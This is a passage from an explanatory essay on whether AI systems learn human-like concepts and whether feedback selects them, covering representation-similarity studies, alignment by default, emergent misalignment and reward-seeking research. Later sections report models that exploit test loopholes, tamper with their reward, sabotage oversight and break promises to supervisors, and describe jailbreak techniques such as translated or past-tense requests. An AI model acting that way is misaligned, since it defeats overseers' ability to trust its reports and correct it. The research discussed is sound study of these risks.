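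| Many kinds of learner find the same summaries | Capable, general-purpose systems in the same environment settle on different concepts |
| People use those summaries too | Trained systems agree with each other but not with people |

For the cleaning robot, this means that only a few facts about a floor matter to anything else, that most capable robots would learn to represent them, and that "clean" is one of them. The first claim, that a compact summary is enough, is the easiest to accept, at least for things like trees and gases. The other two depend on what learning systems do.

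### Measuring similarity between representations

Researchers compare two networks by showing them the same items and measuring representational alignment, the degree to which the networks treat the same items as similar or different. They can't compare the activations number by number because the two lists may differ in length, and the tenth number in one need not mean the same thing as the tenth in the other. If one network takes images and the other takes text, each item is an image with its caption.

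Some measures compare the whole arrangement of items. A common one is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' activations, with one row per item and the average of each column subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the arrangements differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a change of scale. When each network gives a single number per item, CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists.

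Other measures look only at neighbours. Write $S_i$ for the $k$ items that the first network places closest to item $i$, and $T_i$ for the $k$ items that the second network places closest to it. Mutual nearest-neighbour alignment is the average share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common:

$$\frac{|S_1\cap T_1| + |S_2\cap T_2| + \dots + |S_n\cap T_n|}{nk}.$$

Suppose three networks each turn a photograph of a room into one number. There are three photographs each of kitchens, bedrooms and bathrooms, always listed in the same order.

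| Network | Kitchens | Bedrooms | Bathrooms | CKA with A | Agreement with A, $k=1$ | Agreement with A, $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 3 | 20, 21, 23 | 40, 41, 43 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 20, 21, 23 | 0, 1, 3 | 40, 41, 43 | 0.25 | 100% | 100% |
| C | 0, 3, 1 | 20, 23, 21 | 40, 43, 41 | 0.99 | 0% | 100% |

Network B swaps the kitchens with the bedrooms, which greatly lowers the global score but leaves every photograph with the same neighbours. Network C keeps each type of room in place but changes which kitchen is closest to which. Its CKA with A stays near 1, although every photograph has a different nearest neighbour. With $k=2$, the neighbour measure no longer detects the difference between A and C, because the two photographs closest to any kitchen are always the other two kitchens. The choice of $k$ therefore determines how fine a disagreement the measure can detect.

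### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjectured that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more visual tasks had more similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations resembled those of the vision models.

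They suggest several causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to reach the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealised case. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Up to a constant, the ideal similarity between observations $a$ and $b$ is then

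$$\log \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)},$$

which measures how much more often $a$ occurs near $b$ than it does in general. If every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either, these probabilities are the same for images as for captions. A network trained on images and one trained on captions would then learn the same similarities.

A real caption such as "a clean kitchen" fits countless photographs, so captions and images don't match one-to-one. Huh and colleagues accept that two models can't fully converge if their inputs carry different information. Their highest score for alignment between language and vision was only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

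They also reproduced the finding that language models trained only on text place colours at distances from one another that closely match how people perceive them.

### What remains after closer measurement

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on similarity measures because of their width and depth, regardless of what they have learned. If two unrelated representations have $d_x$ and $d_y$ numbers per item, each with variance 1, the expected value of $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2/(n-1)^2$ for $n$ items is $d_xd_y/(n-1)$, not zero. This raises the CKA of wide networks even when they have nothing in common. Depth can raise scores because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs.

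To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images, and recalculated the final score each time. They set the new zero at the score that only 5% of shuffles exceeded. For example, if that threshold is 0.3, a raw score of 0.5 becomes $(0.5-0.3)/(1-0.3) \approx 0.29$.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance, another global measure, fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall geometry.

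*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the global measures depend on them. The paper introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It is the share of links that two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. On the same 204 pairs, this score also generally rose with capability, and its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.968.

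They then gave less credit for shared links whose lengths differed between the networks. Under a tolerant rule, the local score kept 85.6% of its value and the global score kept 83.0%. Under a stricter rule, the scores kept 39.2% and 34.9%. Under a rule that removes 63% of the credit for a 1% mismatch in length, they kept 5.8% and 5.5%. Some drop was inevitable, but the scores' rise with capability also flattened. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on relations between items much more than on distances, both locally and globally.

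The 0.968 is weaker evidence for global convergence than it appears, because the local and global scores are bound to be related. Unless there are ties, a minimum spanning tree links every item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. In network A, they are six of the eight links.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question how local the shared neighbourhoods are. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1% of the collection, and in such a small collection the closest item may not be very similar. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the alignment between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Alignment between models that took the same kind of input stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. The vision-language score held steady only when they kept $k$ at 1% of the collection. Vision and language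 models therefore seem to agree on broad categories and differ on the details within them, much like networks A and C.

Missing detail in the captions explains only part of this gap. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for a set of photographs. Longer captions improved alignment at first, but it leveled off at 100–250 words, still well below the agreement between two vision models.

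It is also unclear whether more capable language models still align more closely with vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levelled off for recent models when they measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative, although language and vision models remain far less aligned with each other than models of the same kind are. Language models also differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene. According to *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), correcting for this changes which models appear most aligned and how alignment appears to vary with model size.

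None of this directly refutes the natural abstraction hypothesis, because natural latents depend on information, not distances. Stretching and bending a representation can change every distance without losing any information, as long as the process is reversible. Distances matter more for translating between two networks in practice, since a simple translation is likely to fail if the networks arrange the details differently.

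High similarity between representations also doesn't determine what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If an internal state occurs both when a room is clean and when it only looks clean, the state could represent "clean" or "clean or apparently clean", so two robots could have perfectly aligned representations and both have the wrong concept.

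### Shared information that may not affect decisions

A system can also represent something without using it. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. In each model, they found the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between the models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode questions in similar ways but work out their answers differently.

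These numbers are hard to interpret. They are raw CKA scores, and in a separate comparison, untrained networks scored 0.864 while trained ones scored 0.612. The high similarity in early layers may therefore come from the networks' shared design rather than from learning. The drop in later layers is also uncertain, because another of the paper's measurements gives a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers.

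The models were also more similar on problems that most of them failed (CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), though the pattern reversed in mathematics. So, at least outside mathematics, similarity between models is not a sign that they are right.

Usama and Chang also trained a probe to read from one model whether its answer would be correct, then used the probe on another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information that the probe used changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, depending on the test. The probe is too weak for these results to show much about whether models share a useful concept of correctness. A similar experiment with a better probe could test whether the cleaning robot's concept of "clean" affects what it does.

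### Agreement that breaks under optimisation

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, proposed a weaker alternative to natural abstractions, modeled on convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs separately evolved similar bodies because they all had to move quickly through water. But that body shape depends on having a spine, and squid, which have none, hunt in the same seas with very different bodies. Similarly, learning systems may reach the same concept because they share data, a need to compress it and some feature of their design, and they could stop agreeing if any of these changed.

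The essay accepts that some stable summaries come from the world itself, and that natural latents describe them. But it argues that agreement between similar systems on a particular concept does not show that the concept is one of these summaries.

Its main example is image classifiers. A classifier's labels usually match people's judgements of which photographs show an apple. But someone can search for a tiny change to the pixels that makes the classifier label the image a toaster while people still see an apple. The classifier's concept matches the human one on ordinary photographs but diverges from it under optimisation, as a proxy objective diverges from the intended one.

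Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suggested that part of the cause is how classifiers learn. People see an object from many distances and with different amounts of blur, whereas a classifier normally gets a single sharp image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave a classifier several copies of each image at different resolutions, with added noise, and combined predictions from several of its layers. They reported that it correctly classified about 72% of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, under a standard attack that could change each colour value by at most 3% of its range.

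Fort and Lakshminarayanan searched for changes to images that would alter the classifier's label, and many of the changes they found made sense to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, for example, the search added a dark outline and kept the white areas as snow. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* concludes that networks trained on internet images will learn human-like visual concepts if their design makes them recognise objects at different scales.

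The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the essay suggests. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers with the published code and ran the same standard attack. Under this attack, the classifiers got 62% right on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. A stronger attack reduced these figures to 11% and 14%.

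The standard attack repeatedly changes the image in whichever direction most increases the classifier's error. The random noise and the rule for combining predictions made that direction hard to find, so the attack failed even though damaging changes existed. Zhang and colleagues instead attacked a version that averaged the predictions, then gave the altered images to the original classifier. Only some of the alterations looked meaningful to people. A classifier may therefore lack the human concept even when people can interpret the changes.

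The example still supports the essay's warning, because a classifier that seemed to share human concepts failed once someone searched harder for disagreements. Fort and Lakshminarayanan similarly distinguish agreement in most cases, which a fixed test can measure, from agreement in all cases, which has to be tested by actively searching for exceptions. They also note that an image altered to fool one network often fools others but does not fool people to a comparable degree. This suggests that networks share some concepts that people lack, which fits the claim that learners converge but counts against the claim that they converge on human concepts.

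A defender of natural abstractions replied in a comment on the essay that the original hypothesis relies only on pressures that nearly all learners share, such as the need to predict well and to save time and memory. If agreement requires anything more specific, the hypothesis becomes weaker and less interesting. Both sides can therefore accept the classifier results and still disagree about whether these general pressures alone would remove the remaining differences as systems become more capable.

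### Different sensors and different goals

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an earlier essay, argues that when systems share concepts, it is almost always because the systems themselves are alike. A system with a colour camera may learn "blue", for example, while an otherwise identical one with a black-and-white camera does not.

Goals can have the same effect. The essay describes a game in which a player moves a cursor around a 6-by-6 grid and can turn each pixel black or white. One player scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, and another for white pixels around the edge and black ones in the middle. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably represent "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "edge" and "middle". A player with unlimited memory might need none of these concepts, because it could store a separate rule for each pixel.

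A defender replied in the comments that different sensors delay convergence but don't prevent it. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but they developed concepts for both as their science improved. The defender expects systems with different goals to converge too, if those goals require general-purpose abilities. A system could simulate every particle instead of using such concepts, but this would take vastly more computation. The defender also expects the natural concepts in an environment to form a discrete set. Weaker systems might use different concepts from that set, but should not use a continuous range of alternatives between them.

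Another commenter pointed out that if both players shared one board, each would have to predict the other's moves and would therefore need the other's concepts. Likewise, the cleaning robot may never represent what its owner means by "clean" if it only has to remove dust, but it is more likely to if it has to predict the owner's reactions.

The appeal to general-purpose abilities makes the hypothesis harder to test. If two systems use different concepts, a defender can always say that one of them was not general enough. For a fair test, researchers would have to specify beforehand which systems count as general, and then compare systems with different sensors, data and goals.

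Current models do not provide such a test, because most of what they learn comes from people. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review evidence that text, images and recordings of brain activity have a common structure. In one study, a method for matching images to words without paired examples sorted pictures into ten classes with 51.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. But Ramidi and Scharp argue this evidence doesn't reveal a fundamental structure of reality, since all the data come from human life on Earth.

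This objection matters less for alignment than for philosophy. Developers need AI systems to share human concepts, and it makes little difference whether aliens would share them too. Agreement that depends on human data may be enough while training continues to use that data. It gives less assurance about a system that later learns mainly from reward, since its concepts may then change in ways that increase its reward.

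### From objects to moral concepts

The evidence for shared concepts is strongest for things like colours and everyday objects. Another study that Ramidi and Scharp describe compared how people and two AI models picked the odd one out from sets of objects, drawing on 1,854 objects in total. The representations researchers derived from the models' choices closely resembled those from people's choices. Many of the underlying dimensions were easy to interpret, such as whether an object was related to animals.

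The inference is weaker for moral concepts. A photograph can show an apple but not a belief in freedom of speech, an example Huh and colleagues use themselves. We therefore learn almost nothing about how a language model or a vision model represents rights or fairness by comparing the two. The agreement found so far between images and text is also mostly about broad categories, whereas moral judgements often depend on fine distinctions, such as that between persuading and manipulating someone.

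Representing moral concepts can help a language model predict text, because people often write about what is right and wrong. But the model could make many of the same predictions by representing what people praise, or what a particular group considers acceptable. In ordinary text, the same actions are usually right, praised and considered acceptable, so a model's agreement with people about those actions doesn't show which concept it has.

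Even people sympathetic to natural abstractions disagree about whether "good" is one. The defender who replied to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* guessed that different kinds of agents would not reliably share the concept, although it might be natural for an agent trying to predict human behaviour. Another commenter argued that human moral instincts are adaptations to living in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. On that account, different human cultures would share the concept, but intelligent creatures that lived like ants might not. Others replied that instincts and concepts are different things, since people understand both selfishness and altruism without being wholly selfish or wholly altruistic.

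The essay discusses Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic language model that led some people to believe training can find a general concept of good. If that concept is natural, it might remain reliable when a much more capable system acts on it. If it depends on the particular data and training, it could match human judgement in almost every familiar case but fail when a system optimises for it strongly. The author does not know which is true.

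The image classifiers give some reason to expect the less reassuring outcome, since strong optimisation made their concepts diverge from human ones even for simple objects. Anyone could see that the altered picture still showed an apple, but with a moral concept, people might disagree about whether the system had made a mistake. Agreement between machines and people about objects therefore makes it plausible that a robot could learn what a clean room is, but it is weak evidence that a powerful system's concept of good would be safe to optimise.

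## Whether feedback will select the intended concept

Even if a robot already represents "clean" much as people do, feedback still has to select that concept over "looks good in photographs" and "satisfies the raters", which fit the ratings at least as well. Which concept the robot learns to pursue depends largely on how easily it can use each one and how often they differ in the training cases.

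### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth described in 2020 how ordinary training might pick the right concept without any special effort. The argument has three premises:

1. A system that learns only to predict its data ends up with a simple embedding of human values. This means that something easy to locate inside it, such as a direction in its activations, tracks what people value.
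2. The feedback that people then give reports their values imperfectly, but it is noisy enough to remain consistent with them.
3. A learner with access to the predictive system reuses this embedding, because that is the easiest way to fit the feedback well. It never finds the better fit that it could get by modelling how people produced the feedback.

Wentworth put the chance that the first premise holds at about 70%, and the chance that the rest of the path works, given that premise, at 10–20%. Multiplying these gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. He roughly halved that estimate for the long term, when the AI would also have to design successors that stay aligned. Even if the first premise were certain, the total would rise only to 10–20%, so most of his doubt is about what feedback does.

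Accurate prediction alone does not guarantee a simple embedding. A simulation of every molecule in a person would predict the person's behaviour and in some sense contain their values, but nobody could locate those values in it. Real networks cannot represent that much detail, so they have to use summaries. Some people object that human values are a jumble of habits left over from evolution, too messy to summarise neatly. Wentworth replies that the biology of a tree is just as messy, yet many networks have a simple feature for trees.

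The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrated the third premise in a comment on the essay. If someone who doesn't speak your language points to two power sockets, you would assume they mean power sockets, not places to avoid touching with a screwdriver, although both ideas fit. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning, made a similar point in a review. If the goal is easy to describe using what a system has already learned from plentiful unlabelled data, the system needs fewer labelled examples. But it still needs some, along with an assumption, which can be wrong, about how the labels relate to values.

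### The feedback window

The second and third premises are in tension. Feedback has to be good enough to indicate what people value, but not so good that the learner can work out how people produced it. Wentworth calls this range a window and warns that it may not exist.

A rough calculation for the cleaning robot shows what the window depends on. Suppose the robot has 1,000 other concepts as simple as "the room is clean", and each disagrees with it about a fifth of rooms. Picking out one concept from 1,000 takes about 10 bits of evidence. "The rater approves" takes 50 more bits to describe than "the room is clean", but the ratings actually follow it, and the two disagree about 1% of rooms. If the rater presses the wrong button with probability $e$, each room on which two concepts disagree supplies an average of

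$$(1-2e)\,\log_2\frac{1-e}{e}$$

bits in favour of the one that the ratings follow. For $e = 10\%$ this is about 2.5 bits. The robot therefore needs about 20 ratings to pick out "clean", and after about 2,000 ratings the better fit of "the rater approves" outweighs its complexity.

| Situation | Ratings needed to pick out "clean" | Ratings after which "the rater approves" wins |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 20 | 2,000 |
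| The rater errs 40% of the time | 430 | 43,000 |
| "The rater approves" takes only 5 more bits | 20 | 200 |
| The two concepts disagree about 20% of rooms | 20 | 100 |

With enough data of the same kind, the robot always stops favoring "clean" eventually. Random mistakes delay this, but they delay the discovery of "clean" by the same factor, so noise helps less than one would expect from Wentworth's argument. A larger difference in simplicity between the two concepts, or fewer rooms where they differ, would help more.

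Stronger optimisation tends to increase the number of rooms where "clean" and "the rater approves" differ. In reinforcement learning, the robot's own behaviour affects which situations occur, and hiding dirt may be an easy way to earn approval. If developers then collect ratings of the new behaviour, more of those ratings favour "the rater approves". If that concept also takes only 5 more bits than "clean", the robot selects it after about 10 ratings, before it has picked out "clean", so there is no window in which the robot has the intended concept.

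Real training follows this trade-off between fit and simplicity only loosely, so the numbers are illustrative. A developer who wanted to stop inside the window would also need to know where it ends, and therefore how often the ratings differ from what people want.

### Concepts close to the intended one

One reader objected that a good predictor of human behaviour would have a concept for what people say they value, and perhaps separate concepts for what different groups say. Since feedback consists of what people say, these concepts would fit it better than the true objective would. Wentworth agreed and said this was basically where the 10–20% figure came from. A reporter that predicts human answers fits the feedback better than one that translates the AI's knowledge for much the same reason.

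The reader suggested temporarily removing the concepts of what people say while the system learns its goal, because these concepts might be easier to find than the concept of what people really value. The reader doubted that this would work.

The AI may at least represent the intended concept alongside competing ones. A commenter in a later discussion pointed out that knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps someone predict students' mistakes. Similarly, an AI might better predict people's muddled statements about their values if it represents what they are trying to express. But the commenter saw no particular reason for the AI's own goals to match that representation.

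It is also unclear which concept people should want the AI to adopt. Byrnes distinguishes the values an ideal philosopher would endorse after long reflection from "human values" as people ordinarily use the phrase. Nobody could reliably recognise examples of the philosopher's values. The ordinary concept needs no theory of natural abstractions, since a model can learn it from text, but people use the phrase in contradictory ways. Byrnes expected an AI that maximised the ordinary concept to produce displays of virtue and do little to improve the world, and thought Wentworth's 10% was much too high.

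Wentworth later clarified that he is fairly confident that the inputs to human values are natural, meaning the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. He is much less confident about values themselves, which vary between cultures far more than ideas of what counts as a tree. The robot might therefore already represent a clear floor, dust and the owner's papers, but still need feedback to learn how much each matters. This weakens the first premise as originally stated. Wentworth replies that values only need to be simple to describe using concepts the system already has, which can be true even if the values themselves are not natural.

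Wentworth's path also relies on developers trying different training objectives and keeping the systems that seem to work. Suppose that out of 100 training runs, 10 produce robots that pursue clean rooms, 20 produce robots that pursue good photographs and 70 produce robots that leave dirt in plain view. Developers can eliminate the last group by checking photographs, but no matter how many they check, 20 of the remaining 30 robots will have the wrong goal. Looking under rugs might expose half of those 20, leaving 10 robots with each goal. But if developers keep retraining until every robot passes, they may end up with one that can predict when someone will look. Wentworth expected this kind of deception to be the main way his path would fail, and noted that it could be unintentional.

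### Concepts that may not translate

The objections so far assume that the AI has human-like concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth considers the alternative. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, expects the AI's concepts to be deeply alien in the places that matter. Translating a human concept faithfully into its concepts might then take such a long description that instilling it would require extremely precise training. Small errors in the translation would become disastrous once a powerful system optimised for the result. Wentworth gave this view about 10–20% weight and said that a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable if it were true.

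Yudkowsky replied that he expects some overlap, particularly in concepts used only to predict the natural world, such as electrons. He expects less overlap in concepts about possible actions, and much less in reflective ones, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. What counts as "easy to understand", for example, depends on who is trying to understand it. He considers human values heavily reflective. Whether a room feels welcoming, for instance, depends much more on human feelings than whether its floor has crumbs on it.

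Commenters answered that an AI can learn reflective concepts from the outside. A person could discover what an extraterrestrial species finds easy to understand without having a similar mind, and an AI that has to predict people has reason to learn what we find easy to understand. This makes it more likely that a translation exists, but it doesn't show that training would use it. Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether training would use the translation, as he doubts that machine learning can reliably aim an AI at any intended goal. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do that either.

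### A narrow lesson and a broad change

Researchers can test whether training reuses existing concepts by fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a small dataset). If the data fit both a narrow lesson and a broad one, the model's answers on other subjects show which it learned.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

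*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models first learn to imitate many kinds of characters, or personas, from text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the assistant being competent and well-meaning and 1% to it being malicious. A malicious assistant inserts a security flaw half the time, and a well-meaning one does so by accident 1% of the time. After training on one flawed program, the probability of malice is 34%, and after two it is 96%. If the user has asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it, so the probability stays at 1%.

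In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They generated 6,000 questions with correct and incorrect answers in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning and tested which ones changed the model's behaviour.

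The most influential feature, called the "toxic persona", responded most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers. It also perfectly distinguished the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The feature's activity rose when as little as 5% of the data was bad, but misaligned answers appeared only when at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

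Wang and colleagues found the same spread in reasoning models that they trained with reinforcement learning to give incorrect answers. A reward is a single number, with far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. This is close to Wentworth's third premise, with a malicious character in place of human values.

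Nadaf tested more directly whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. He ran the same answers through a 14-billion-parameter model twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful. The differences in activations defined a small set of directions that were largely the same across medicine, finance, sport and code. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding these directions to the model without fine-tuning raised the rate from zero to as much as 45.4%.

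The removal also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so it might have destroyed the ability to represent any bad character. Nadaf used only one model, which had already been trained as an assistant, so it is unclear whether the directions came from the original text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the directions did come from that text. The paper identifies features for deception, manipulation and similar traits in four openly available models, and steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. A search of a million web documents for text related to the influential features found many stories about villains and domination.

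The broad lesson also seems easier to learn than the narrow one. Soligo and colleagues reached this conclusion in work cited by *Knowingly Wrong* (2026). In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to find a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong examples. They could also predict a model's alignment scores after fine-tuning from activations measured before fine-tuning.

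Other results complicate this account. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to represent personas, as well as shifting it from one persona to another. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the cause of the spread is an open question and cites evidence that measured rates change substantially with the judge and the cutoff. Nadaf's own runs on code did not reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues had found. Fine-tuning on insecure code led to 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers, compared with 4.5–8.0% for the educational version.

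Training may be able to select good concepts as easily as bad ones. After Wang and colleagues trained the model they had fine-tuned on insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice worked nearly as well. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes a feature that is linked to the model's usual role as an assistant and that became less active after training on bad advice. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that a direction representing the assistant exists before assistant training, when it seems to correspond to helpful, professional people.

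However, quick recovery can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers corrected for length, the models could switch repeatedly between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

These experiments make it likely that fine-tuning often selects broad concepts that a model already has. They are weaker evidence that it can select human values. A model can act like a villain with only a crude concept of one, but a system that optimises for a crude version of what people want may do great harm. The experiments also do not test the feedback window, because raters can see the difference between good and bad advice. Testing it would require training in which the grader approves of something other than what people want.

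### Learning to please the grader

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic created such a case by training models on coding tasks with loopholes that let a program pass the tests without solving the problem. Some models learned about the loopholes from their instructions and others from artificial documents. Models that learned to exploit the loopholes also behaved in misaligned ways in unrelated tests.

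*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with openly available models. It found that reward hacking was much more consistent than the misalignment that followed. In four runs, the models learned to hack from about 70,000 artificial documents, without hints. Overall misalignment scores in these runs ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%, but much of that came from one test about framing a colleague, where rates ranged from 15% to 65%. On questions from the study by Betley and colleagues, the rates were only 2.1–3.5%. One of the two models used in these runs also drifted slightly towards misalignment when the loopholes were closed, so hacking may not explain all of its score.

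Wang and colleagues had likewise found that training a model to cheat on coding problems increased deception and sabotage of oversight without causing broad misalignment. Learning to cheat apparently does not always lead a model to adopt a generally malicious persona.

Feedback may instead select a concept closer to "do whatever earns reward here". In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a large model on 80 real training environments they knew were exploitable. In later simulations, the model tampered with its own reward and attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key. Its written reasoning showed strong concern with satisfying the grader. But it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or when misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. The researchers found no sign that it sought to preserve itself or to gain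 reward beyond the current task. Ordinary tests of behaviour gave little hint of the problem.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured how sensitivity to the grader changes during training. The researchers took several versions of a model saved during a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 and fine-tuned two copies of each on artificial documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative, while the other learned the reverse. If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points. The gap would be 100 for a model that always followed the grader and −100 for one that always followed the leadership.

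The gap tended to grow during training, whereas preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. Honesty followed the same pattern. In one test, a model promises its supervisor not to use a tool and then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit rewards. That model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

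One would expect this if stronger optimisation closes the feedback window, but that does not establish the cause. The o3 run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, and such training might have reduced the gap. Its rewards also may not have come from people. Even so, if training on rewards makes a model attend more to its grader, Wentworth's hope that the learner never discovers how people produce feedback looks less plausible for systems that get a lot of this training.

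### The argument from jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to provide help it has learned to refuse. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, an essay from February 2026, treats jailbreaks as a test of whether models adopt simple human values. The rule against helping people cause obvious, serious harm is easy to state and common in the training text. Raters rarely get it wrong in clear cases, and companies have strong reasons to enforce it. The essay argues that if alignment by default works anywhere, it should work here. Yet models have given harmful answers when someone translated the request or put it in the past tense. The essay concludes that the models learned narrow rules that produce refusals in familiar cases.

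One reply is that many jailbreaks make the model produce a different character, so the assistant persona may still have good values. The essay's author answered that what matters is whether the whole system is safe, and that alignment by default should make the good persona dominant. This answer is convincing about safety, but it changes what jailbreaks are evidence of. A model could have learned the right values for its usual character but too little about when to stay in character.

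Another reply is that a jailbroken model may be gullible rather than misaligned, because some jailbreaks use a false story in which helping would be the right thing to do. But this doesn't apply to translated requests, which contain no such story. Marks and colleagues offer a third explanation for attacks that use strings of apparent nonsense found by automated search. They suspect these strings disrupt the model's portrayal of the assistant, much as getting an author drunk might make a character behave strangely.

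Jailbreaks are strong evidence that feedback has not tied refusals to the intended concept reliably enough to hold up when people search for exceptions. They count less against Wentworth's original argument, because he gave success only about a 10% chance and did not expect it to be highly reliable. Refusals in ordinary use are also some evidence that training has selected something near the right concept, which the essay's narrow-rules account allows.

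The essay's case for inner misalignment depends on its claim that jailbroken models recognise that the request is harmful, an inference from the amount of text they were trained on. Researchers could test this claim by probing a model for harmfulness while it answers. If the probe still detects harm, and changing that feature no longer affects whether the model refuses, then the model has the relevant concept but the prompt has stopped it from influencing refusal. If the probe detects nothing, the prompt has probably kept the model from recognising the harm, and better training on recognising harmful requests might help.

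## Learning human-like features before learning the reward

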